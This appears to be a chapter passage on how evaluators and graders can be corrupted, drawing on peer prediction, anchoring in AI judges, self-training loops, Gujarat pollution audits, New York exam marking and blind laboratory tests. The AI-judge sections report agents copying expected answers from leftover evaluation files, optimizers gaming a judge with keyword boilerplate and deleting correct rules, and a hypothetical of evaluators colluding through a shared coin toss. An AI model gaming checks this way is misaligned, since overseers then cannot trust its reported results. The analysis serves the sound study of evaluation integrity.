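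Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a simpler method for pass-or-fail rulings in 2013, which uses several cases. Suppose Ann and Ben both rule on submission A, Ann also rules on B, and Ben also rules on C. Each earns a point if their rulings on A match, and loses a point if Ann's ruling on B matches Ben's ruling on C. Neither knows beforehand which submissions will earn points and which will cost them. The expected score is therefore

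the chance of agreeing on the same case − the chance of agreeing on different cases.

Subtracting agreement on different cases removes the reward for giving the same ruling regardless of the case. If Ann and Ben pass everything, they always agree on case A, but Ann's ruling on case B also always matches Ben's on case C, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

Now suppose that they read the code and each has the code judge's error rates, with independent errors. The chance that they agree on the same submission is

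0.2 × (0.6² + 0.4²) + 0.8 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.76.

Each reviewer fails 20 percent of submissions, so their verdicts on two different submissions match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their expected score is 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08. Two reviewers who never made a mistake would score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that honesty earns the highest reward under this method if one evaluator's "pass" makes the other's "pass" more likely, and likewise for "fail". The only other strategy that earns as much is for both evaluators to report every pass as a fail and every fail as a pass.

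Scales with more than two grades are harder to protect from gaming. If one reviewer gives an essay a 1, another may be more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. The two reviewers could then raise their own scores by agreeing to call every 2 a 1. Shnayder and colleagues checked how often grades have a pattern that rules out this gain, using 325,523 peer assessments from a large online course platform. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades had it, and none of the questions with more than three did.

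Their remedy, the *correlated agreement* method, gives a point for any pair of grades that occurs together more often than expected by chance. In the essay example, a 1 and a 2 would count as agreement, so reviewers would gain nothing by merging them. The operator has to know which pairs these are or estimate them from many past reports.

These guarantees assume that each evaluator's ruling depends only on what that evaluator observed, apart from any private randomness. An operator that runs both evaluators can easily break this assumption. It could have both compute the same number from a submission's text, then pass the submission if the number is even and fail it otherwise. This acts as a shared coin toss for each submission. The evaluators would always agree when ruling on the same submission and would agree half the time when ruling on different ones, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That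 is more than six times what the honest reviewers scored, and more than perfect reviewers would score. Shuffling the submissions doesn't prevent this, because the number comes from the submission's text.

An operator can unintentionally violate the assumption. If it runs two copies of the code judge that always give the same ruling, they will earn 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, the same score as two perfect reviewers. Peer prediction then rewards errors the copies share, just as comparison with a related grader does.

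The proofs also assume that evaluators care about their reports only because of the payment. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more business. An operator that sells the coding model under review is in the same position. Shnayder and colleagues also cite a 2016 objection by Gao and colleagues that evaluators may coordinate on something other than the quality of the work. Gao and colleagues suggested checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Reports based on the shared coin toss would fail this check, since they would be right only half the time.

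### Seeing an earlier score

An earlier score can also influence an evaluator that gains nothing by agreeing with it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They estimated 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

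Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight AI judges for the same effect. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the test, a judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second version added a note saying that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about quality. A third version mentioned the revision but no score. In total, they obtained 185,271 usable scores.

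Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the full note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of scores at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1, although the texts had not changed. Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed, and the effect was weakest for code review. The note added an attempt number as well as a score, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the score.

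When GPT-4.1 judged a piece of creative writing, any earlier score below the pass mark shifted its answer from mostly 5 to almost always 4, and how low that score was made little difference. On a summary, however, its answers rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. Each result comes from a single text chosen for closer study.

The researchers then used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, each with a human label. The company's AI classifier had labeled 219 messages correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 errors and corrected 21.6 percent of them when it could not see the classifier's label, but only 11.3 percent when it could. For the 219 correct cases, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 68 percent, and it gave the suggested wrong label to 17 of the 167 messages that it had labeled correctly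 without seeing a suggestion.

We can use these counts to estimate the accuracy the company would measure if it used GPT-4.1 to grade its classifier. The classifier was right on 49.7 percent of the messages. Without seeing the classifier's labels, GPT-4.1 gave the same label on 146 of the messages the classifier got wrong and 167 of those it got right, so the measured accuracy would be 313 out of 441, or 71 percent. When GPT-4.1 saw the wrong labels, it repeated 181 of them. If seeing a correct label did not make it less likely to agree, the measured accuracy would be at least 348 out of 441, or 79 percent. Most of the inflation comes from shared errors, and anchoring on the classifier's labels adds about eight points.

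Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier results eliminated its average loss of accuracy when it saw wrong labels in the compliance task, but did not reduce the drop in its scores for the summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. Leaving earlier scores out of the judge's instructions is the more direct solution, where the work allows it.

Telling human judges to ignore past results doesn't always work either. In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty studied figure-skating competitions in which the starting order in the second stage gives judges clues about how skaters did in the first. The judges relied on those earlier results despite explicit instructions not to, which biased the rankings.

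### Training on one's own verdicts

An AI developer can tie a model's later rulings even more closely to its record by training it on its own verdicts. In *self-rewarding* training, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and then trains to prefer the ones it scored highest. *Meta-rewarding*, a follow-up from the same year, also has the model judge its own verdicts and train on the better ones, so the same model acts as evaluator, subject and grader.

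Such a loop could help at first and then do harm, as the code judge example illustrates. Suppose the company trains its coding model on the programs that the judge passes, and the retrained model produces sound and faulty programs in the same proportions as its training data. Assume also that the 60 percent of faults the judge catches are all of an obvious kind, and that it always misses the other 40 percent. As before, it wrongly fails 10 percent of sound programs.

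| Rounds of training | Programs that are sound | Programs that the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 92.2% |

The first round improves the code by removing the obvious faults. After that, the judge's sensitivity is zero, since the only faults left are the ones it can't detect. Each later round discards a tenth of the sound programs and none of the faulty ones, so the quality of the code falls. By the tenth round the model is worse than it was at the start, but its pass rate has risen every time, so a company that looked only at pass rates would have no reason to stop. Actual training does not reproduce its data so exactly, and these numbers only illustrate the direction of the change.

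*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar problems in loops that ran for months on commercial work, mostly reviewing contracts and compliance documents. These loops rewrote a model's instructions instead of retraining it. One AI model proposed changes, and the system tested them on a set of cases and kept those that scored best.

In one of them, a single kind of labeling error led to the removal of correct rules. The software that imported human reviewers' decisions looked for a particular piece of text in each record and labeled the clause as compliant if that text was missing. As a result, it labeled an agreement "compliant" even though the agreement lacked its required tax clauses. When the AI agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's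 instructions, and the agent's score went up because it no longer reported the violation.

Another optimizer learned to have the agent begin each explanation with a standard passage full of terms the judge favored, and the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. According to Wahi, the agent had become no better at finding defects.

Old evaluation records can also let agents cheat. In some early runs, agents opened files left over from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases, while the same agent instructions scored 68.1 percent without access to the files. The cheating came to light because the expected answer for one case mistakenly treated a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would have reported.

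The AI judges themselves were hard to improve this way. In one early test, the optimizer replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's output and silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version. A person discovered the mistake later.

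Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its guide. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference scores on 80 percent of them, but on all 54 directories it matched only 51.9 percent. Four rounds of more detailed guidance brought no improvement over the original 46.3 percent. The best result, 51.9 percent, came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, but that is a gain of only three directories and could easily be chance. Humans had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39, so the figure mostly measures how often one AI model agrees with another.

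The best evidence that a loop worked comes from a set of 100 cases. The team used 81 for optimization and held back 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 and by 10.5 on the 19. The gain on the 19 amounts to two cases, while rerunning a test unchanged typically moved the result by at most one case. Other changes did serious damage. One lowered the pass rate in one set from 88.9 to 33.3 percent, and the system reversed it.

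These are one engineer's reports on systems he helped build, and they do not show how often such loops succeed or fail elsewhere. Wahi recommends fixed rules that can overrule an AI judge's approval. One of these rules reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate. It would have caught the drop to 33.3 percent, but it would not have reversed the deletion of the tax rules, because the wrong label made the deletion look like an improvement.

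## Separate graders and who appoints and pays them

Having someone else grade the operator's evaluator would make many of the faults described so far harder to produce. But a grader that is independent in one respect can still depend on the operator in others. If the code company hires an outside firm to grade its judge, the company still chooses the firm, pays it, and can replace it next year if the grades are low. Switching to a grader from another model family may reduce shared errors, but the company keeps all these powers.

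### Choosing, paying, checking and dismissing

Someone has to choose an evaluator or a grader, pay it, check its rulings, and decide whether to keep it. Reformers often take only one of these powers away from the interested party.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives examples from US finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had argued unsuccessfully for making companies change auditors periodically. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that companies must pay for ratings in advance. A company that dislikes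 its rating can no longer withhold the fee, but it can go to another agency next time.

Who pays a grader seems to affect its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

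### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. Here the auditor is the evaluator, the plant is the subject, and each reading is in effect a ruling on whether the plant is within the legal limit.

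The board recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

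The researchers and the board tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new arrangement.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant, at a price they agree | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
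| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a random 20 percent |
| Who can drop the auditor | The plant, or the board for false reports | The board |

The colleges' visits were *backchecks*, which are independent second measurements of something the evaluator has already judged. College staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.

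In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to a track record that someone else scored, based on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results across eight pollutants were as follows.

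| | Within the limit, by backcheck | Within the limit, by audit | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8% |
| New system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4% |

These are shares of readings, not plants, because a plant can meet the limit for one pollutant and exceed it for another. The last column is a net figure, so if auditors wrongly reported some clean readings as violations, the true share of false passes was higher.

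If the backchecks are correct, the table gives the auditors' maximum sensitivity, meaning the largest share of violations they could have caught. Under the old system, 44.3 percent of readings were over the limit but auditors reported only 15.5 percent as over, so they caught at most 35 percent of violations. Under the new system, they caught at most 86 percent.

Under the old system, auditors' false reports clustered just below the legal limit, where a reading passes the plant without looking suspiciously good. For suspended particles, an air pollutant with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, auditors put 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the backchecks put only 19 percent there. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, and the backchecks found 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors placed 39 percent of plants in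 the band just below the limit and the backchecks 14 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 37 percent of readings in that band under the old system and 18 percent under the new one, against 9 to 10 percent in the backchecks. The new system therefore reduced this kind of false reporting but did not end it.

Advance notice of audits probably explains only a small part of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheckers were, so some may have run their filters harder on audit days, and even an honest auditor would then have measured less pollution than the plant usually emitted. But plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and the gap nearly disappeared there.

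About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Emissions under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's penalties may explain why the reduction was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when a plant exceeded it tenfold, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants, since capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11.

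### Which part deserves the credit

The experiment gave randomly chosen plants the whole package, so it shows that the package worked but not how much random assignment of auditors, central payment, backchecks and the bonus each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test each one separately.

The researchers do have weaker evidence about two of the parts. When the bonus began, pollution readings from auditors under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old one, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the jump could also reflect other changes. The researchers reassigned plants to auditors at the start of each year, and the number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27. The evidence on backchecks comes from the end of the experiment, when the colleges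 visited plants under the old system for the first time. Audit firms with a recently visited plant began to report more accurately at other old-system plants, presumably because they realized that anyone could now be checked.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. The improvement therefore can't come only from more honest firms joining the program. It also can't be simply that higher fees gave firms enough money to do careful work, since a firm would have had that money for all its plants under both systems.

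The researchers also give economic reasons why each part might fail alone, though the experiment did not test them. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and occasional backchecks would do little to stop that. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. They estimate that honest measurement added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average, so on average the raise alone did not cover the added cost. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the laboratory work.

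The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, saying that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that auditors do better when the companies they audit don't select and pay them. The blogger added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. But the law prescribed the old system, and the audited party hired the auditor in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of. The objection still limits what one can infer from the size of the effect, because an operator whose grading is already fairly honest has much less false reporting to remove.

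In 2012, Gujarat's board approved random allocation of auditors, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), one of the study's funders. India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules' gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could still damage auditors' credibility.

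### The New York Regents examinations

Grading in New York's high schools was distorted even though nobody was paying for good results. To graduate, students must pass state-set Regents examinations in five core subjects. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. Officials also judged schools partly by their students' results, so schools had an interest in the marks their teachers gave.

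A paper received a score from 0 to 100, with pass lines at 55 and 65 for different diplomas. In mathematics and science, state guidelines required other teachers to re-mark papers that scored between 60 and 64. Principals could order a second marking for scores of 50 to 54. The rechecking was one-sided because no rule required it for a paper that scored 66. Both markers also came from the same school.

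Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million core papers that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Without remarking any of them, they estimated how many scores teachers had raised. They first counted the papers at each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores around the pass lines. The curve then gave the number of papers to expect at those scores if nobody had interfered. Their estimate averages two gaps:

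raised papers = ½ × [(expected − actual, just below the line) + (actual − expected, at or just above it)].

Suppose the curve predicts 500 papers with scores from 60 to 64 and 100 with a score of 65, but schools reported 240 and 360. That is 260 fewer papers than predicted below 65 and 260 more at 65, so teachers raised about 260 papers, or 43 percent of the 600 expected from 60 to 65.

The real figures were close to this. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised the scores on 44 percent of the papers within reach of a pass line, or nearly 6 percent of all core papers. The share of papers within reach that were raised varied by school, from 24 percent at the 10th percentile to 56 percent at the 90th.

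Students could not have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converts marks into scores. Honest correction of marking errors would have moved some papers down and others well past the cutoff, but in mathematics and science almost all the extra papers sat exactly at 55 or 65. Scores from the city's elementary and middle schools, whose tests the state marked centrally, showed no such jump.

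In February 2011 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the suspicious scores. In May the state's Board of Regents banned re-scoring, and in 2012 about half of the city's high schools joined a trial in which teachers from other schools marked the papers. The trial covered about 107,000 exams that June, according to Chalkbeat's *Teachers give new Regents exam scoring system mixed reviews* (2012). All the city's high schools used the new system in 2013. The table shows the estimated share of papers within reach of 65 whose scores teachers raised.

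| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: own school marks and re-scores | 73% | 62% |
| 2011: own school marks, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012: trial schools' papers marked elsewhere | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013: all papers marked elsewhere | none detected | none detected |

The 2010 figures are higher than the earlier average partly because they count only the 65 line, which by then mattered far more than 55. The large drop in 2011 came after both the ban and the newspaper stories, so the ban may not have caused all of it. The evidence for outside marking is clearer, because in 2012 both groups had gone through the same scandal and ban, and only the trial schools' remaining excess disappeared. Dee and colleagues point out that no school moved to outside marking while re-scoring was still allowed, so nobody knows whether outside marking would have been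 enough without the ban.

### A stake without a payment

Dee and colleagues found little support for the idea that teachers raised scores because their schools were under pressure to show good results. Teachers raised 60 percent of the papers within reach in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems for rating schools began, and 42 percent from 2008 to 2010, when both were running. Schools with a D or F from the city raised 43 percent, about the same as those with an A or B. In an experiment that offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents results, those schools raised slightly fewer papers than the others.

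The researchers suggest that teachers were mainly being kind to students who had narrowly failed. Local habit also mattered, since a school's history of raising scores in a subject predicted later score-raising much better when the same teachers were still there. A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma.

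An operator that only asks who pays the grader would miss this kind of interest. An engineer at the code company may want the judge to look good because a friend built it, even if her salary doesn't depend on the score. Outside marking removed both the school's interest in the score and the teachers' familiarity with the students, so we can't tell from the Regents data which mattered more.

### Cost and knowledge

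Separating graders costs money. Gujarat's new fee was nearly twice the old price, not counting the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues estimate the total cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive, and their estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution is incomplete.

New York's change was also difficult to run. The city gave the publisher McGraw-Hill a three-year, $9.6 million contract to scan exams and send them to markers' computers, according to Chalkbeat. Chalkbeat's *After two companies botch test scoring city to recoup money* (2013) reports that in the first full year, some papers went missing for weeks and teachers collected overtime while waiting for a handful of answers to mark. The city cancelled the contract and planned to go back to marking on paper.

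These failures came from one scanning system. The New York State Education Department had warned that marking by people with no stake in the results would be challenging, but it pointed to districts in eastern Suffolk, on Long Island, that already marked their Regents exams jointly. It expected that a shared system for sending anonymous answers to markers would reduce both costs and tampering. Backchecks can be even cheaper, because the original evaluator stays in place and only a sample is checked again.

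Outside graders may also know less about the subject than the people they replace. One New York teacher told Chalkbeat that she had taught English for 14 years and was now supposed to mark geometry. The study of the Regents scores would not have detected any random errors she made, because random errors in both directions don't create an excess of scores at 65. The disappearance of that excess in 2013 shows that teachers had stopped raising scores to the passing mark, but it doesn't show whether marking became more accurate overall.

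The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by choosing colleges whose staff measured the same pollutants at other plants for a living. They suggest assigning an evaluator for longer than a year when the subject takes a long time to learn, as a large company's books do for accountants. A longer assignment lets the evaluator learn the subject better, but it also gives the evaluator and the evaluated more time to become friendly.

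### When one funder pays both

An evaluator and its grader may also depend on the same source of money. A central pool stops a plant from rewarding an auditor for a particular reading, but whoever controls the pool can still favor auditors or backcheckers who cause little trouble. Gujarat's pollution board had some reason to favor them. Manufacturers complained in court that the board had never acted on the audit reports (Pande 2016), and in 2010 the High Court ordered it to follow up on them. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, so the results don't show how well the system works when a regulator does both.

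The code company would have the same problem if it paid a pool of three grading firms and assigned each batch to one of them by lottery. No firm could win more work with one generous grade, but all three would know that the company could close the pool, and they might grade leniently to keep it open. The company could reduce this pressure by fixing the fees and contract length in advance and giving up the right to end the contracts early. It would still decide whether to renew them, unless someone else held that power or paid the firms.

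### Who grades the graders

If auditors need backcheckers, backcheckers seem to need checking too, and so does whoever checks them. Random backchecks make this regress less of a problem, mainly because a backchecker has less to gain from a false result. The Gujarat colleges held a different class of license and would never audit the plants in the sample, so a plant had no future audits to offer them. To be safe, a plant would have had to win over both its auditor and whichever college came to backcheck, without knowing in advance whether one would come.

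The work also shrinks at each level. Suppose backcheckers re-measure a random fifth of 1,000 audits, and each further level re-measures a random fifth of the one below. The levels then contain 200, 40, 8 and one or two cases. The total never exceeds 250 extra measurements, however many levels there are, and every measurement below the top level has a one-in-five chance of being checked. But the upper levels soon have too few cases to reveal much about the people being checked, and someone still has to appoint the last grader and trust its work.

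More levels of checking don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. The auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, so a method that gave the auditors falsely low readings would have given them to the backcheckers too.

The experiment relied on a single level of backchecks, and the colleges that did them also took most of the final emissions measurements. If the colleges went easy on plants under the new system, they could have made auditors look more accurate, and plants look cleaner, than they were. But that would not explain why auditors themselves began to report more violations. Over the two years, auditors under the old system reported 83 percent of readings as within the limit, and those under the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to do so. Duflo and colleagues warn that two years is a short time, and that backcheckers might begin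 to collude with auditors if the system lasted longer.

The Regents study detected what the teachers were doing from the scores alone, which shows that an outsider can sometimes check graders without appointing another one. This works only when graders push results over a known cutoff. If a school had added three points to every paper, its scores would still have formed a smooth curve, and the researchers' method would have missed the change.

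## Blind tests and cases with known answers

An operator can also protect a track record by withholding information from the people who might distort it. Researchers call this *blinding*, and it can help even when the operator employs both the evaluator and the grader.

### What to hide, and from whom

The code company could start by removing authors' names from submissions. A human reviewer who can't tell which programs came from the company's own coding model can't deliberately go easy on them. Removing names does less to prevent self-preference in an AI judge, which may favor familiar-looking code even when it is unlabeled.

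The company could also hide the judge's rulings from the grader. The grader then can't copy a ruling or drift toward it, as AI judges did when they saw earlier scores. But a grader with the judge's weaknesses will still make many of the same mistakes.

Finally, the company could mix *known-answer cases* into the judge's ordinary work. These are cases whose right answer someone established before the judge saw them, such as a working program into which an engineer has inserted a bug. If the staff who run the judge can tell which cases are tests, they can handle those cases more carefully. Suppose 100 submissions are tests, and an engineer quietly corrects half of the 16 mistakes the judge makes on them. The track record will show 92 percent accuracy, while accuracy on customers' submissions stays at 84 percent.

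Each measure deals with only one kind of gaming. Disguising the test cases would not stop a grader from voiding the ones the judge got wrong, and none of these measures would stop the company from testing 20 versions of the judge and publishing the best result.

### Announced and disguised samples

Laboratories have the longest experience with disguised tests. In *proficiency testing*, an outside program sends a laboratory samples whose contents the program already knows, then scores the answers. Most programs are open, meaning the samples are labeled as tests and arrive on a schedule announced in advance, so a laboratory can give them to its best technician or run them twice.

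In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (1977), LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues prepared urine samples containing drugs and had hospital administrators and methadone center officials send them to their usual laboratories as ordinary patients' specimens. The same laboratories received identical samples by mail through a regular Center for Disease Control proficiency testing program.

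Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020), in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, report two comparisons of blind and declared tests from the 1970s, covering 24 and 10 laboratories. In both, the laboratories missed more drugs when they did not know they were being tested. In the blind tests, they also reported more drugs that were not there in the first comparison but fewer in the second, so the effect on false alarms is unclear.

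*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) describes a later trial with 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. The researchers took drug-free urine, added drugs to some samples at levels comparable to casual use, and left the others as blanks. The laboratories again appeared to miss more drugs in the disguised samples, although the researchers had significant difficulties with the blind part of the trial.

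The clearest figures come from blood tests for lead. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent samples disguised as patients' blood to up to 42 certified laboratories, which also received the same blood in samples they knew were tests. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per deciliter of the target or within 10 percent, whichever allowed more, so a laboratory could report anything from 6 to 14 for a true level of 10. Results were unacceptable for 4.5 percent of the open samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones.

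In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on open and disguised samples. Seven passed on the open samples but fell below the pass mark of 80 percent acceptable results on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect whether a laboratory passed. The lenient pass mark helps explain this, since a laboratory with the average disguised result, 82.3 percent acceptable, would still pass. A customer who learned only that the laboratory had passed would not see the difference, and one who relied on its error rate on open samples would expect far too few mistakes.

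Special care may not explain the whole gap, because a disguised sample also passes through ordinary collection and paperwork, where people can make mistakes before anyone measures lead. But patients' samples take the same route, so the disguised tests are a better guide to the results patients receive.

### A perfect record in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence mainly for the city's police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality division has submitted invented cases since 2015. For a drunk-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the vendor's label, puts the tubes in a police evidence kit and makes up a driver. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names. By 2018 the division aimed to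 submit test cases equal to 5 percent of each section's completed work.

By the end of that year the division had submitted 973 cases and the analysts had completed 901. The center judged all 901 satisfactory. Analysts had recognized 51 of them as tests, including 31 of the 284 completed drug cases. Some had noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

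The center learns about these failures because it rewards analysts for reporting them. An analyst who spots a test and explains how receives a gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. The drawback is that the reward made analysts more alert to tests, but without it the center would know less about how well its disguises work. The 51 still would not include an analyst who suspected a test and kept quiet.

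If every case had the same chance of an error, 901 cases without one would put the error rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That calculation depends on what the center counts as an error. In one test, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request for fingerprinting, and the drug analysis then made fingerprinting impossible. The center changed its procedures after both cases but still counted them as satisfactory.

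In a third case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. Hundl and colleagues attribute the methamphetamine to contamination while the quality division was preparing the sample. They may well be right, but the same organization prepared the sample, analyzed it and decided who had made the mistake.

The treatment of unclear results makes a bigger difference. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 disguised cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. The table includes only comparisons where the known answer was "same gun" or "different guns".

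| True answer | Examiners correct | Inconclusive | Examiners wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 | 0 | 143 |
| Total | 304 | 225 | 0 | 529 |

Every definite answer the examiners gave was correct, so the center can truthfully report no errors. But they gave definite answers in only 57 percent of the comparisons, and in only 26 percent of those involving different guns. Neuman and colleagues put the inconclusive share at 40.3 percent, but they included 29 items that were unfit for comparison in the denominator. Without those items, their counts give 42.5 percent.

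"Inconclusive" is often the proper answer, because some guns barely mark their bullets and the division deliberately included difficult evidence. If the center counted every inconclusive result as an error, it would encourage examiners to guess. Leaving these results out of the score is also a problem, because an inconclusive result does little to help a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet. The Houston researchers published the full counts.

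The center also sometimes hides one firearms examiner's conclusions from the colleague who checks them. In an ordinary check, the second examiner can read the first one's notes. In 8 of the 40 checks where the notes were hidden, the two examiners initially disagreed. They discussed each case until they agreed, so the final reports don't show the disagreements. Without a matching count from ordinary checks, we can't tell how many of those disagreements the notes would have prevented.

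### Why few laboratories disguise their tests

In 2014, 98 percent of US forensic laboratories used some kind of proficiency test, but only 10 percent used blind ones, according to Mejia and colleagues. The share using blind tests had been above 20 percent in 2002. Federal laboratories were much more likely to use blind tests (39 percent) than state, county and municipal ones (5 to 8 percent).

Cost is one reason. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001) estimated that a blind DNA test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an announced one. The Houston lab found cheaper methods, such as reusing drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. In 2018 it spent about $30,000 on supplies for disguised cases, nearly all of it on blood samples, and $28,000 on announced tests from outside vendors. These figures exclude wages, and Hundl and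 colleagues suggest that a program like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

A laboratory also needs help with blind tests from the people who send it work. Houston deals mostly with one police department, but the forensic laboratory of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, serves more than 100 agencies. Police officers who are friendly with an analyst may give a test away. Staff also have to keep invented fingerprints and DNA profiles out of national databases. In Peterson and Gaensslen's first ten DNA trials, one laboratory recognized its case as a test. Two other cases were never completed, one because of a backlog and the other because the researchers and the police miscommunicated.

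Laboratory directors may also fear what they will find. Many forensic disciplines have historically claimed error rates of zero, and a court can order a laboratory to hand over its test results. Houston publishes its results online, but many managers at a 2018 meeting on blind testing thought this might be impossible where they worked.

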